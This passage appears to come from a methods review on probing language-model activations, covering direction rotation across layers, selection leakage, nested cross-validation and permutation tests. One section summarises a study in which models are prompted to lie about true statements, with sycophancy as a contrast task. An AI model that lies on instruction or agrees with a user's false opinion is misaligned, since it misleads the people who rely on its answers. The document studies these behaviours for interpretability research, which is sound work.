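The table gives the most likely interpretation of combinations of results at a later layer, with each layer centred separately. "Low" means close to the score with shuffled labels.

| Refitted, full activation | Refitted, fixed basis | Frozen | Further measurement | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
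| High | Low | Low | Captured difference has fallen | The category turned out of the basis |
| High | Low | Low | The difference inside the basis is as long as before, but the spread within categories has grown | New variance swamped the category in the basis |
| Low | Low | Low | The means have moved together | The category is lost, at least to linear probes |
| Low | Low | Low | The means are as far apart as before, but the spread along the line between them has grown | New variance swamped the category along its own axis |
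| High | High | Far below chance | The difference points the opposite way | The category axis reversed |
| High | High | Near chance | The difference lies along other directions in the basis | The category turned within the basis |
| High | High | High | The line between the means has turned and become longer | The model added a new difference and kept the old one |

Procrustes alignment can check the rows that involve a rotation. If the whole arrangement rotated, the frozen probe regains its accuracy on aligned test items and CKA is high. If only the category's subspace rotated, CKA may also be high, but the alignment may miss the rotation because the fitted matrix R mostly matches the directions with more variance. Alignment doesn't fix swamping, because a rotation can't shrink the new variance.

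Intermediate scores often mean that several changes happened at once. If accuracy falls from 98% to 90% in the full space and from 98% to 65% in the basis, the category has become somewhat harder to read overall, but that doesn't explain most of the fall in the basis.

### True and false statements under instructions to lie

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two other models whether statements were true, with a system prompt that told the model either to be honest or to lie. For each condition and layer, they computed a factuality direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at one token. The two conditions' directions started out roughly parallel, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. They used PCA only for plots and computed the cosines between directions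 in the full space, so a poorly chosen basis can't explain the rotation.

They also fitted a linear classifier in each condition, and both classifiers had high accuracy. So the information was still readable when the model lied, even though the direction differed.

They defined a rotation score as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The score averaged 1.45 over 148 lying prompts and 1.40 in a task about left and right from another person's viewpoint. To test for significance, they shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times and recomputed the score, which gave p < 0.0001 for both tasks.

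Hallucination served as a contrast, because a model that doesn't know an answer has no known fact to transform. In this task, true and false statements separated less clearly and formed curved shapes in the later layers, so a single direction describes them poorly. The rotation score of 0.88 was still significant (p = 0.0003). The score of 1.16 for sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, was not (p = 0.63), although the paper lists sycophancy among the tasks with rotation. The raw scores are therefore hard to compare between tasks. In the sycophancy prompts, the user also always calls true statements false and false ones true, so the supposed factuality direction may partly reflect the user's words.

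A fixed factuality direction could also produce the result for lying. Let t be a difference between true and false statements that is the same in both conditions, and a the difference between preparing to answer "True" and "False". The honest direction is t + a. Since the main analysis includes only trials in which the model follows its instructions, the lying direction is t − a. If t and a are perpendicular, the cosine between the two directions is

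(‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

The cosine is 1 when a is zero, 0 when a and t are equally long, and −0.8 when a is three times as long as t. The measured directions can therefore go from parallel to nearly opposite even if t does not rotate. To test this, one could train a probe on equal numbers of honest and lying trials, so that the answer no longer predicts the truth. If the probe can distinguish true from false statements at the late layers, those layers still carry a factuality signal common to both conditions.

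Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs. Replacing a few heads in the middle layers shifted both the answers and the rotation, while replacing random heads had almost no effect on either. They write that this doesn't directly establish that rotation affects behaviour, and suggest that the two have a common cause.

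Their cosines compare two conditions at the same layer, so they don't show whether the direction in either condition changes between layers. If both directions turned by 80 degrees between layers 10 and 11, the cosine between them could stay at 1, while a one-dimensional basis from layer 10 would lose most of the category in both conditions.

### Following one direction through depth

Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, compares a concept's direction between layers. Using 35 models and seven concepts, such as negation and credibility, Henry measures separation at layer l as

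S(l) = ‖m_A − m_B‖ / √(½(tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

where m_A and m_B are the category means, and tr Σ_A and tr Σ_B are the total variances within each category. Directional stability is

DS(l) = d̂(l) · d̂(l − 1)

where d̂(l) is the unit vector between the means. A "concept allocation zone" is a range of layers around a local peak in S(l).

S(l) is the square root of the separation score described with the other probes, and like that score, it counts variance that a probe could ignore. In the example with 4096 coordinates, S is 4/√4096 = 0.06, even though a probe scores 97.7%. Henry acknowledges that S(l) need not track how separable the categories are, and that a few rogue dimensions can dominate it.

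The sign of DS(l) also matters. If a direction reverses, DS(l) is −1, but the rotation measure in the companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), is 1 − |DS(l)|, which gives zero. Ignoring the sign makes sense for comparing subspaces, but it hides the reversal that takes a frozen probe from 97.7% to 2.3%.

Many concepts have more than one peak. In 34 such cases, the average cosine between the directions at the shallow and deep peaks ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts, which corresponds to angles of roughly 83 to 66 degrees. If the example's axis turned by those angles without changing length, a one-dimensional basis from the shallow peak would give 59% to 79% accuracy at the deep peak.

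Henry leaves open whether these are two separate features or one direction that turns gradually. In some models, the cosine between adjacent layers dips as low as 0.35 between the peaks, which suggests a switch, but in a separate check such dips didn't reliably coincide with the low points of S(l). It would help to measure how much of the deep difference lies along the shallow direction, in absolute length and relative to the noise. The later layers added a second difference to the first if that component has kept its strength, and replaced the first if it has faded.

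The rotation also matters less in practice than it might seem. A direction taken from the end of a zone and tested at the next layer beat the direction from the peak in 69% of 493 comparisons. Against a control at the same depth, it won only 53% of the time, which was not significant. The advantage therefore seems to come from probing deeper, whether or not the direction has settled. The August 2026 version of this work is the better one to cite, because it withdraws several claims from the first.

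### Groups of layers in Gemma 2 2B

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) compared whole subspaces across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They selected the features active on more than 20% of tokens from sparse autoencoders trained on those layers. For every pair of layers, they computed the median principal angle between the subspaces these dense features span.

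Layers 0 to 4 have similar subspaces, as do layers 10 to 22, while the last few layers differ strongly from the earlier ones. Early features often track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, middle ones track topics, and many of the last ones affect the output, for instance by favouring next tokens that start with a certain letter. The number of dense features rises in the last two layers, but larger subspaces would lower the angles expected by chance, so their size can't explain the large angles there.

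A fixed basis from layer 15 would probably represent such features well from layer 10 to layer 22, and much less well in earlier or later layers. This doesn't show where animals and tools separate, because a category's direction can rotate within a stable subspace or lie outside it. The median also treats all directions in a subspace alike. Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Each pair spans one well-defined direction and a second that depends on how the pair deviates from being exactly opposite. The second direction may reflect chance in the autoencoder's training.

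### Task subspaces during training

The same questions arise when comparing training checkpoints. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, trained linear probes for nine tasks, such as part of speech and topic, on checkpoints of BERT models from five random starting points. They treated each probe's weights as a subspace and measured the principal angles between the subspaces from successive checkpoints.

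Between 1000 and 10,000 training steps, when performance rose steeply, the subspaces turned by about 45 degrees from one checkpoint to the next. Late in the 2-million-step training run, they still turned by 5 to 20 degrees, even though performance on many tasks had almost stopped changing. A frozen probe could therefore get worse over several checkpoints while refitted probes show no loss.

Factors other than a turn in the representation could also contribute to these angles. Each probe learns how to weight the model's layers, and the weighting shifted towards deeper layers during the early phase, so part of the 45 degrees may reflect a move between layers. Retraining a probe on the same checkpoint can also change its subspace, and the angle between the two resulting subspaces would be a useful baseline. The angles measured late in training suggest that this effect is at most 5 to 20 degrees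 in a mature model, but it could be larger early on. Checkpoint spacing also matters, because the representation has more time to change when more training steps separate two checkpoints.

Models trained from different random starting points had subspaces more than 80 degrees apart at the same training step, even though their performance was similar. They may still organise the information in the same way, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. Even identical arrangements of the items could lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. Comparing such models requires Procrustes alignment or CKA, with the same items for both.

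## How chosen dimensions come to fit the tested categories

In a subspace study, the researcher chooses which singular vectors to keep, how many, at which layer, in which basis and for which items. If the researcher makes any of these choices by looking at how well the tested categories separate, the study will overstate the separation. This problem, called selection leakage, can happen even when the researcher fits the probe on some items and scores it on others, because the test items may have influenced these choices.

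| Route | How a paper might describe it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking singular vectors by category separation on all items | The five most discriminative components | Some vectors separate these particular items by chance |
| Choosing the rank, band, layer or reference basis by the reported score | Accuracy at the best layer | The highest of many scores is partly the luckiest |
| Dropping categories that don't cluster | The six clearest categories | The average describes only the categories that did well |
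| Building the item set from the categories | Forty animals and forty tools in one template | The categories dominate the variance by design |

### Five directions from pure noise

Suppose a researcher labels 20 items "animal" and 20 "tool", but the activations are noise, with independent normal values of variance 1 along each of 100 directions. The directions come from other data, such as an SVD of activations on a larger collection of text, because 40 items have at most 39 principal components. Whatever the researcher does, a probe will label 50% of new items correctly on average.

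The average of 20 items has a variance of 1/20 along each direction, so the difference between the two category averages has a variance of 0.1. Let D be the distance between the averages in the kept directions. A nearest-centroid probe then labels a share of about Φ(D/2) correctly when the researcher scores it on the same 40 items. For five directions chosen in advance,

D² ≈ 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so accuracy ≈ Φ(0.35) = 64%

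Now suppose the researcher measures the difference along all 100 directions and keeps the five with the largest. The square of a standard normal value is 1 on average, but the five largest of 100 such squares average about 5.4. This gives

D² ≈ 5 × 0.1 × 5.4 = 2.7, so accuracy ≈ Φ(0.82) = 79%

Ordinary overfitting accounts for the 14 points between 50% and 64%, and selection accounts for the other 15. The apparent accuracy rises to about 86% with 1000 candidate directions instead of 100, and falls to about 60% with 200 items per category and 100 candidates. The problem is therefore worst when there are few words per category and many candidate directions.

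Plots can mislead in the same way. *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data* (Maindonald and Burden, 2005) discusses low-dimensional plots meant to show known groups in data with many more features than observations. A scatter plot of the two best directions from the noise example would also show some separation between animals and tools, and a reader couldn't tell from the plot that those directions were chosen from 100 candidates.

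### Why cross-validating the probe doesn't repair this

Many researchers would cross-validate the probe after choosing the five directions. In leave-one-out cross-validation, for example, they compute the category averages from 39 items, classify the remaining one, and repeat this for every item. The table shows approximate results for the noise example.

| How the researcher scores the probe | Five directions chosen in advance | Best five of 100 |
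|---|---|---|
| On the items that supplied the averages | 64% | 79% |
| Leave-one-out for the probe only | 50% | 75% |
| Leave-one-out for the selection and the probe | 50% | 50% |
| On new items | 50% | 50% |

Cross-validating the probe removes the ordinary overfitting but leaves most of the selection effect. The top five directions were chosen because they mostly separate the animals from the tools, and that choice used the labels of all 40 items, including the one now held out. The probe can still learn from the other 39 items which side of a direction is the animal side, and a held-out animal is more likely than not to lie on that side. The held-out item is therefore not an independent test.

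When the researcher repeats the ranking without the held-out item, that item's label has no influence on the directions. The five directions differ somewhat between folds, and accuracy returns to chance.

### The same mistake in brain scans and gene data

Neuroscientists and geneticists met this problem before language-model researchers did, because they also had far more measurements than observations. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known warning. It used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within one brain region, the researchers used all the scanning runs to select the voxels (small volumes of tissue) whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, training a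 classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones.

The classifier identified both the object's category and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on randomly generated numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels without the test data, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original selection had therefore created the task result and exaggerated the category result, and no one could have told the two apart from the original scores alone.

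Selecting by one contrast can also bias a test of another. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. After locating the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels, they compared A with B on the same data. A test at the 5% level found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels in which noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be included in the region. Similarly, a researcher who picks singular vectors because they separate animals from tools shouldn't use the same animal items to show that those vectors also separate animals from plants.

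Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 14% gave too little information to judge. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim in some of them, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues didn't conclude that all these papers were wrong. They suggest that researchers who can't avoid a biased analysis visibly mark the affected results.

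The study of false and impossible statements in Gemma 3 4B that fitted a separate PCA at each of four layers includes an example of such labelling. Its author used only 85 prompts to search 16,384 sparse autoencoder features for ones that respond to one class of statement, such as necessary falsehoods. For each class, the author kept the two features with the highest standardised average activity among those active on at least 5% of that class's prompts. With almost 200 features per prompt, some would probably look selective even if the classes had no effect. The author calls this an in-sample exploration and gives no p-values, which makes it clear that the selected features are hypotheses.

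In genetics, several groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to tell cancerous from healthy tissue, or one type of leukemia from another, with almost no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two of the data sets, one with 62 colon samples and 2000 genes and the other with 72 leukemia samples and 7129 genes. When they chose genes one at a time using all samples and cross-validated only the classifier, the error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukemia with three genes. The errors rose to about 15% and 5% when they repeated the gene selection in every fold.

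They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times and selected genes for each shuffled set. When they cross-validated only the classifier, the average error was below 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128, even though the labels were meaningless. When they repeated the gene selection within each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%. That is close to guessing, since 40 of the 62 samples were tumors, and randomly guessing "tumor" in the same proportion would be wrong about 46% of the time.

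In the leukemia data, unlike in the noise example, the selected genes did separate the two diseases, and the corrected error was still only about 5%. Selection leakage makes a score unreliable, but it doesn't show that the categories are absent.

### Choosing a rank or layer by its score

A researcher who never ranks individual vectors can still choose the rank, band, layer or basis by test accuracy. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% at each of 32 layers, and the researcher measures it on 40 test items. Each measurement would have a standard deviation of 7.9 points from chance alone. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies would average about 66%. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the actual average would be lower, though still above 50%. With 2000 test items, choosing the best layer this way would add at most 2 or 3 points.

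A study that tries 32 layers, eight ranks and three reference bases has 768 scores to choose from, but readers can't tell this if the paper reports only the best layer, rank and basis. The number of scores matters less if they are nearly equal. Kazei's peak accuracy stayed within 5 points when the number of components varied from 4 to 64, so choosing the best number of components could not have added more than 5 points to the peak.

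Choosing dimensions on the test questions is also less of a concern when the claimed effect is large. Hu and colleagues preferred 256 unembedding directions because false answers were detected best with that number. If they made this choice on the questions that produced their final scores, those scores are somewhat too high. But on NQ Open the chosen directions beat random ones by 30 points. Choosing among a few sizes could explain a lead of 2 points, but is unlikely to add anywhere near 30.

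Researchers may not notice that they are choosing analysis settings based on their results. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* commends Höfel and Jacobsen for stating in an early study that they chose their time windows after inspecting the differences between conditions. More often, according to the review, researchers alternate for months between preliminary plots and tests until they lose track of which came first. Choosing a layer after looking at a plot of accuracy against depth is also a choice based on results.

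Reporting the candidates that failed helps readers judge how much selection took place. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests several ways of separating true from false statements in small language models. One coordinate separates them with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.795 on one data set and 0.656 on another. The paper also reports that other candidates, including the second and third SVD directions, add at most 0.02. Readers can therefore see that the successful coordinate was one of several candidates and that none of the others came close.

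### Dropping categories that don't cluster

Suppose a study tests 15 pairs of categories, each on its own 40 test items, and the true accuracy is 75% for every pair. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the researcher reports only the five best pairs, their average will be about 82%. The extra 7 points come entirely from choosing which results to report, even though the probes and the split into training and test items are sound.

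Dropping individual items has a similar effect. Six of the colon samples had doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, their estimate of the selection bias fell almost to zero. They warn that this result is not reassuring, because a classifier will make few errors on any set of genes once the difficult samples are gone. In a probing study, the difficult items might be a bat that falls among the birds, or a biophysics paper that falls between physics and biology. If these items do belong to their categories, the score should include the probe's errors on them.

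The reason for an exclusion matters more than the number of items it removes. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance because these fields had too few abstracts, which they could tell without looking at any activations. Acharya and colleagues left a model out of one check because its probes scored 50% on 25 of 27 concepts. To their credit, they reported this failure. Such a uniform result may well come from a fault in the probes, so the exclusion is defensible. But it depended on the outcome, and it left only two models in the check.

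*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists retrospectively removing outliers and forming subgroups as types of circular analysis. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, but when researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, the less active ones appear to become more active afterwards. Their first measurements were low partly by chance, so their second measurements are likely to be higher.

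Selecting words at one layer can also distort comparisons between layers. Suppose a researcher keeps only the animals and tools that lie furthest apart at layer 10, then measures their separation at layer 20. Some of those words were far apart because of peculiarities of layer 10's activations, so the categories will tend to be closer together at layer 20 even if the model represents them equally well at both layers. A plot of separation against depth would then peak at layer 10 because of the choice of words.

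### Items built from the categories

The choice of items can also determine whether the categories appear in the leading components. Suppose animals and tools are equally common and their average activations are 2 units apart. That separation gives a variance of 1 along the line between the averages, and the spread within each category adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. In varied sentences, 30 other directions each have a variance of 3 because the contexts differ, so the category direction comes 31st. If the researcher puts every word into the same template, those 30 variances fall to nearly zero and the category direction may come first.

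Both results are correct for the items that produced them, but it would be wrong to conclude from the template that the difference between animals and tools is a main axis of the model's activations in general. Testing on held-out words doesn't reveal this error if the researcher puts them into the same template, because the template simplifies their variance in the same way. Ranking vectors by how well they separate the categories inflates the score on a given population of items. Here the score may be accurate, but the researcher designed the population around the categories.

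It is often reasonable to choose items that a few dimensions will fit. Deerwester and colleagues picked nine titles so that two dimensions would suffice to illustrate their method, and they said so. The problem arises when a paper presents that fit as a discovery. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses "circular" broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as new, and estimates that the problem has affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. In a subspace study, the existing knowledge would be the list of animals and tools the researcher used to build the items.

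A less obvious way to fit the dimensions to the categories is to revise the items until the plot looks right. A researcher may try ten templates and keep the one in which the first two components separate the categories most clearly. Each SVD is computed without the category labels, but the researcher used them to choose among the ten templates. If the chosen template did better partly by chance, it would separate new words less clearly. Even if its advantage is real, the result describes only one template out of ten.

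### When the label moves from one component to another

Even when researchers build items around a contrast, they can't be sure which principal component will capture it. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used nine data sets of paired texts, in which one text makes a true statement and the other a false one, for instance by naming the right or wrong country for a city. They recorded activations at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, once at the word that gives the answer and once at the period after it. They subtracted one activation of each pair from the other, computed the principal components of the differences, and tested how well each of the first five components alone classified the texts.

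The table compares the first component's accuracy with that of the best of the five. The number in parentheses identifies the best component when it is not the first.

| Data set | Answer word, first | Answer word, best of five | Period, first | Period, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 56% | 94% (4th) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 51% | 97% (2nd) |
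| Amazon reviews | 94% | 94% | 53% | 92% (2nd) |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| EntailmentBank | 82% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| SNLI | 77% | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| COPA | 54% | 71% (2nd) | 49% | 65% (5th) |
| RTE | 49% | 68% (2nd) | 58% | 66% (2nd) |
| Average | 82.2% | 86.2% | 68.9% | 85.2% |

For the cities, the label is in the first component at the answer word and in the second at the period. For the comparisons, it is in the first at the answer word and in the fourth at the period. Over all 18 combinations of data set and token, the first component averages 75.6% and the best of five averages 85.7%. Always reporting the best component instead of the first would therefore raise the average by 10.2 points. The gain is 4.0 points at the answer word and 16.3 at the period.

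Selection bias explains only part of this gain. About two thirds of the gain comes from just three cases: comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews at the period. There the best component scores between 92% and 97%, while the first is close to chance. Schouten and Bloem also tested a method that ranks directions by how far the variance of the differences exceeds the variance of the activations themselves. This method uses the pairing of the texts but not which text is true, and its top direction scored 93%, 99% and 93% in the same three cases. Since directions found without truth labels are just as accurate, the signal must be real. The first component misses it, probably because the activations vary a lot along that component for other reasons.

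The remaining third, or 3.3 points, comes from COPA and RTE and is harder to trust. The best components there score between 65% and 71%, but scores in the high sixties are not unusual for a minor component. In data sets where the first component encodes the label, another component often reaches 60% or more. It reaches 67% in two cases and 77% in a third, SNLI at the answer word, where it ties with the first component. At the period, the method without truth labels scored only 48% on COPA and 58% on RTE, so it doesn't support the higher figures.

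In COPA, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme values along their method's top direction at the answer word. They found that this direction tracked sentiment, because one option in a pair often describes something bad and the other something good. The second direction predicted truth with 70% accuracy. They had reason to examine it because the first two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, but they identified it as the truth direction by its accuracy. They also compared the 70% with an older method's 68% on COPA, which was the best result from 30 random starts with a median of 55%.

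Schouten and Bloem include the component scores to explain why the first component sometimes fails, and they don't recommend picking the one that scores best. A researcher who wants a single good direction may still be tempted to do so, because no fixed component number scores well on all the data sets and the truth labels offer the easiest way to choose.

### The reply that SVD uses no labels

Researchers sometimes answer concerns about leakage by pointing out that SVD is unsupervised. That is a good answer if they compute the SVD from the training items only and keep the top k components by variance, with k fixed in advance. The test items and their labels then don't influence the subspace, and a high test score reflects a real difference between these categories in these items.

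Held-out accuracy is weaker evidence if the SVD includes the test items, even without their labels. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, accuracy stays at chance, because no transformation of the activations alone can help a probe predict labels it hasn't seen. But when the categories do differ, including the test items in the SVD can distort the estimate of how well they separate. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that label-free steps before cross-validation can bias its result in either direction.

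Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, measured the effect for PCA on 20 biomedical data sets, most of them on gene activity, with between 30 and 121 samples each. They compared the error when PCA includes all samples with the error when each fold has its own PCA, using

1 − (error with one PCA of all samples) / (error with a new PCA in each fold)

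If the errors are 15% and 20%, for example, the measure is 0.25. As a rule of thumb, they call values from 0.1 to 0.2 medium and from 0.2 to 0.4 strong. In several settings, running PCA first led to medium or strong underestimates of the error. Normalising the data first, which also uses no labels, had no noteworthy effect in any of the cases they studied.

One reason is that each item strongly influences the components when there are few items in a high-dimensional space. With 40 items and 4096 coordinates of independent noise, an item included in the SVD has a typical coordinate of about 11 along the first component, while a new item has one of about 1. A test item used to fit the components therefore looks much more like the training items than a new item would. The effect shrinks as the number of items grows, so it is a bigger concern for a study of 60 words than for one of 40,000 abstracts.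 Repeating the SVD in each fold takes little compute in either case.

The reply fails completely once the researcher uses labels to choose among the components. Take 40 items of pure noise again, and compute their 39 principal components without looking at the labels. Their explained-variance scores add up to 1, so five components chosen in advance have a combined score of about 0.13. The five with the highest scores have a combined score of about 0.49. A linear probe on those five labels

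Φ(√(0.49/0.51)) = 84%

of the same items correctly, compared with 65% for five components chosen in advance. The SVD was blind in both cases, and the labels entered only when the researcher ranked its output.

Category labels can also influence the selection of items before the SVD. Suppose a researcher plots 200 words on the first two components, removes 30 that lie on the wrong side for their category, and runs a second SVD on the remaining 170. Calling the second SVD unsupervised would be accurate but would omit that the researcher used the category labels to choose its 170 words.

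## Checking the selection on new items and new categories

A researcher can prevent selection leakage by making every choice on one part of the data and scoring the result on another. If the second part contains new animals and new tools, the score shows whether the chosen directions separate those two categories in general. Finding out whether they also separate vehicles from furniture requires a test on categories left out of the selection.

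### Listing the choices and grouping the items

Before computing any scores, the researcher writes down every candidate layer, reference basis, rank and band, and the rule for choosing among them. The plan should also list exclusions, such as dropping words of more than two tokens. Registering this plan publicly lets readers compare it with the paper. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that two of its preregistered predictions failed.

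Next, the researcher sorts the items into groups that no split may divide. A group might be a word in all its templates and inflections, or a question with its paraphrases and translations, as in *Beyond Accuracy*. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps prompts that share a noun, a pair of names or a pair of numbers in the same fold for nearly all its probes.

Splitting a group of related examples between the training and test sets can make a probe's accuracy too low or too high. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes to detect when a text contradicts what a model has memorised. The examples came in nearly identical pairs, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set, and accuracy at layer 8 was 24%. Keeping pairs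 together raised it to 56%. Near-copies with the same label, such as "hammer" in two templates, would make accuracy too high.

A good average can hide this problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probes positions in long sequences, where neighbouring positions have similar labels. Across 240 combinations of model and sequence type, the median R² was 0.986 with randomly split positions and 0.976 with whole sequences held out. But for one slowly changing sequence type in Qwen3.5-9B, holding out whole sequences lowered R² from 0.88 to 0.74.

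Grouping by word still leaves the same templates in both the training and test sets. To test new words in new templates, a researcher can train on half the words in half the templates and test on the other words in the other templates. This leaves half of the word-template combinations unused.

### The nested loop

With the groups in place, an inner loop chooses among the candidates and an outer loop scores the choice:

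```
candidates = all allowed combinations of basis, layer, band and rank
divide the groups into 5 outer folds

for each outer fold:
    rest = all groups outside this fold
    divide rest into 5 inner folds
    for each candidate:
        for each inner fold:
            fit mean, scaling, SVD, ranking and probe
                on the rest of the inner data
            score the probe on the inner fold
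    best = candidate with the highest average inner score
    refit mean, scaling, SVD, ranking and probe for best on rest
    score once on the outer fold

report the average outer score and all five choices of best
```

The five outer folds may choose five different subspaces, so the average score measures the performance of the selection procedure rather than that of any one subspace. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to these designs, makes this point and warns that nesting can't correct wrong labels, unrepresentative items or an outer split that puts related items in both the training and test sets.

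Reporting the choices made across the outer folds shows how well the data determine them. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a brain-imaging study, lists the ranks that its inner loop selected most often over 200 outer folds. If ranks 4, 8 and 64 are selected about equally often across the outer folds of a probing study, the results don't support the claim that the category occupies eight dimensions, even if the average accuracy is reliable.

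The effect of choosing and scoring on the same data varies. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) classifies mathematical reasoning as valid or invalid from a measurement at a single layer. In all seven models tested, validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy, by 4.6 points on average. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) probes whether a model's answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B, a nested choice among 1 to 16 dimensions gave an AUC of 0.905, against 0.910 for a fixed choice of eight. For GPT-2-Large, the nested result was higher, at 0.788 against 0.761. This is good evidence that the number of dimensions mattered little there. But the inner loop chose only the number of dimensions, so the comparison doesn't measure what choosing a layer would add. The inner folds, unlike the outer ones, were ungrouped, which could have led to a worse choice of dimension but couldn't have inflated the outer score.

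The main drawback is computing time. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of inner fits as outer folds times inner folds times candidates. With five folds in each loop and 768 candidates, there are 19,200 fits. Most take little time, because one SVD per training set and layer can be reused for every rank and band.

### Two selections carried over to new data

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, trained a recurrent network on the histories of students using a tutoring platform. They wanted to know whether single principal components of its activations tracked two quantities: how well a student answers relative to expectation, and whether the student's activity addresses weak points. From the first 16 components, they picked the pair that correlated best with the two quantities on training students, then used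 the same pair for new students.

On the new students, the component chosen for the second quantity correlated with it at 0.62, averaged over six training runs. A supervised method that can combine all directions reached correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 along its two axes. The network therefore encodes both quantities well, but single components measure at least one of them poorly. Wu and colleagues label the analysis post hoc, meaning they decided to run it after their main work, but the new students did not influence which pair they picked.

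A selection can also work on new items without being specific to its category. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) selects groups of sparse autoencoder features for each part of speech, then tests them on new tokens. The groups remained active on their own part of speech, but some were also active on others. A researcher who selects directions for animals should therefore score new tools and plants along them, as well as new animals.

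### Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search

A permutation test measures how well the same search would do if the labels were meaningless. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns everything that used them, including the choice of directions, rank and layer, and records the final score. After B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

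The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.005 with 199.

A shuffle test is too lenient if the researcher keeps the chosen directions and shuffles the labels only before fitting the last classifier, because those directions were chosen to suit the real labels. In the noise example, the best five of 100 directions gave 75% accuracy when the researcher cross-validated only the probe. Shuffling the labels after choosing the directions gives scores around 50%, so the 75% looks significant even though the data are pure noise. If the researcher chooses five new directions after every shuffle, the shuffled scores are also around 75%, and the real score is no longer unusual.

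Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured this difference in 25 simulations of wearable-sensor data that contained no effect. An inner loop chose among eight candidate methods. At the 5% level, shuffling the labels only for the winning method gave a false positive in six simulations (24%), and repeating the selection for each shuffle gave one in a single simulation (4%). The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few simulations.

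Rerunning the competition also raised the average score with shuffled labels to 0.557, above the chance level of 0.5, which a correct nested loop shouldn't beat. Alve saw a similar rise in real data and couldn't rule out that it came from pooling the outputs of different methods, whose scales may differ. A full rerun helps here too, because any flaw in the analysis affects the shuffled scores as well as the real one.

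Many programs use the labels to balance the categories across folds when they split the data, so they must also make new folds after each shuffle. Alve noticed the problem because the average shuffled score in one data set was only 0.471. Making new folds raised the average to at least 0.49.

The permutation test should shuffle labels by word, so that all versions of a word receive the same new label. Forty words in 20 templates give 800 activations but only 40 independent labels. Similarly, each participant in Alve's simulations contributed 8 to 30 recordings. A test that treated the recordings as independent found a nonexistent effect 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 10% for the permutation test by participant.

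*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* applies the test to a direction from an SVD. For 45 pairs of true and false sentences, it takes the first singular vector of the differences at each of 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and uses the highest cross-validated AUC, 0.938, as the test statistic. It then repeats the scan of all the layers after each of 200 shuffles, which swap the labels "true" and "false" at random within pairs. The shuffled scores averaged 0.588, so choosing the best layer raised the AUC about 0.09 above chance even with random labels. None of the shuffled scores reached 0.938, which gives p = 0.005.

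This p-value accounts for the choice of layer, but the AUC of 0.938 may still be slightly too high as an estimate for new sentences, and only an outer test set can correct it. The p-value is also a poor measure of the effect's strength. On a mixture of 250 pairs from two other data sets, the AUC was only 0.638, yet p was again 0.005, the minimum possible with 200 shuffles.

Testing each layer separately doesn't account for choosing among layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) probes 8192-dimensional activations on only 100 items. It sets the probe's penalty by nested cross-validation and reruns the procedure 200 times per layer. This is a sound test for any one layer, but highlighting the best layer requires a further correction. Yen instead compares the highest score over layers 8 to 28 with the highest score after each shuffle.

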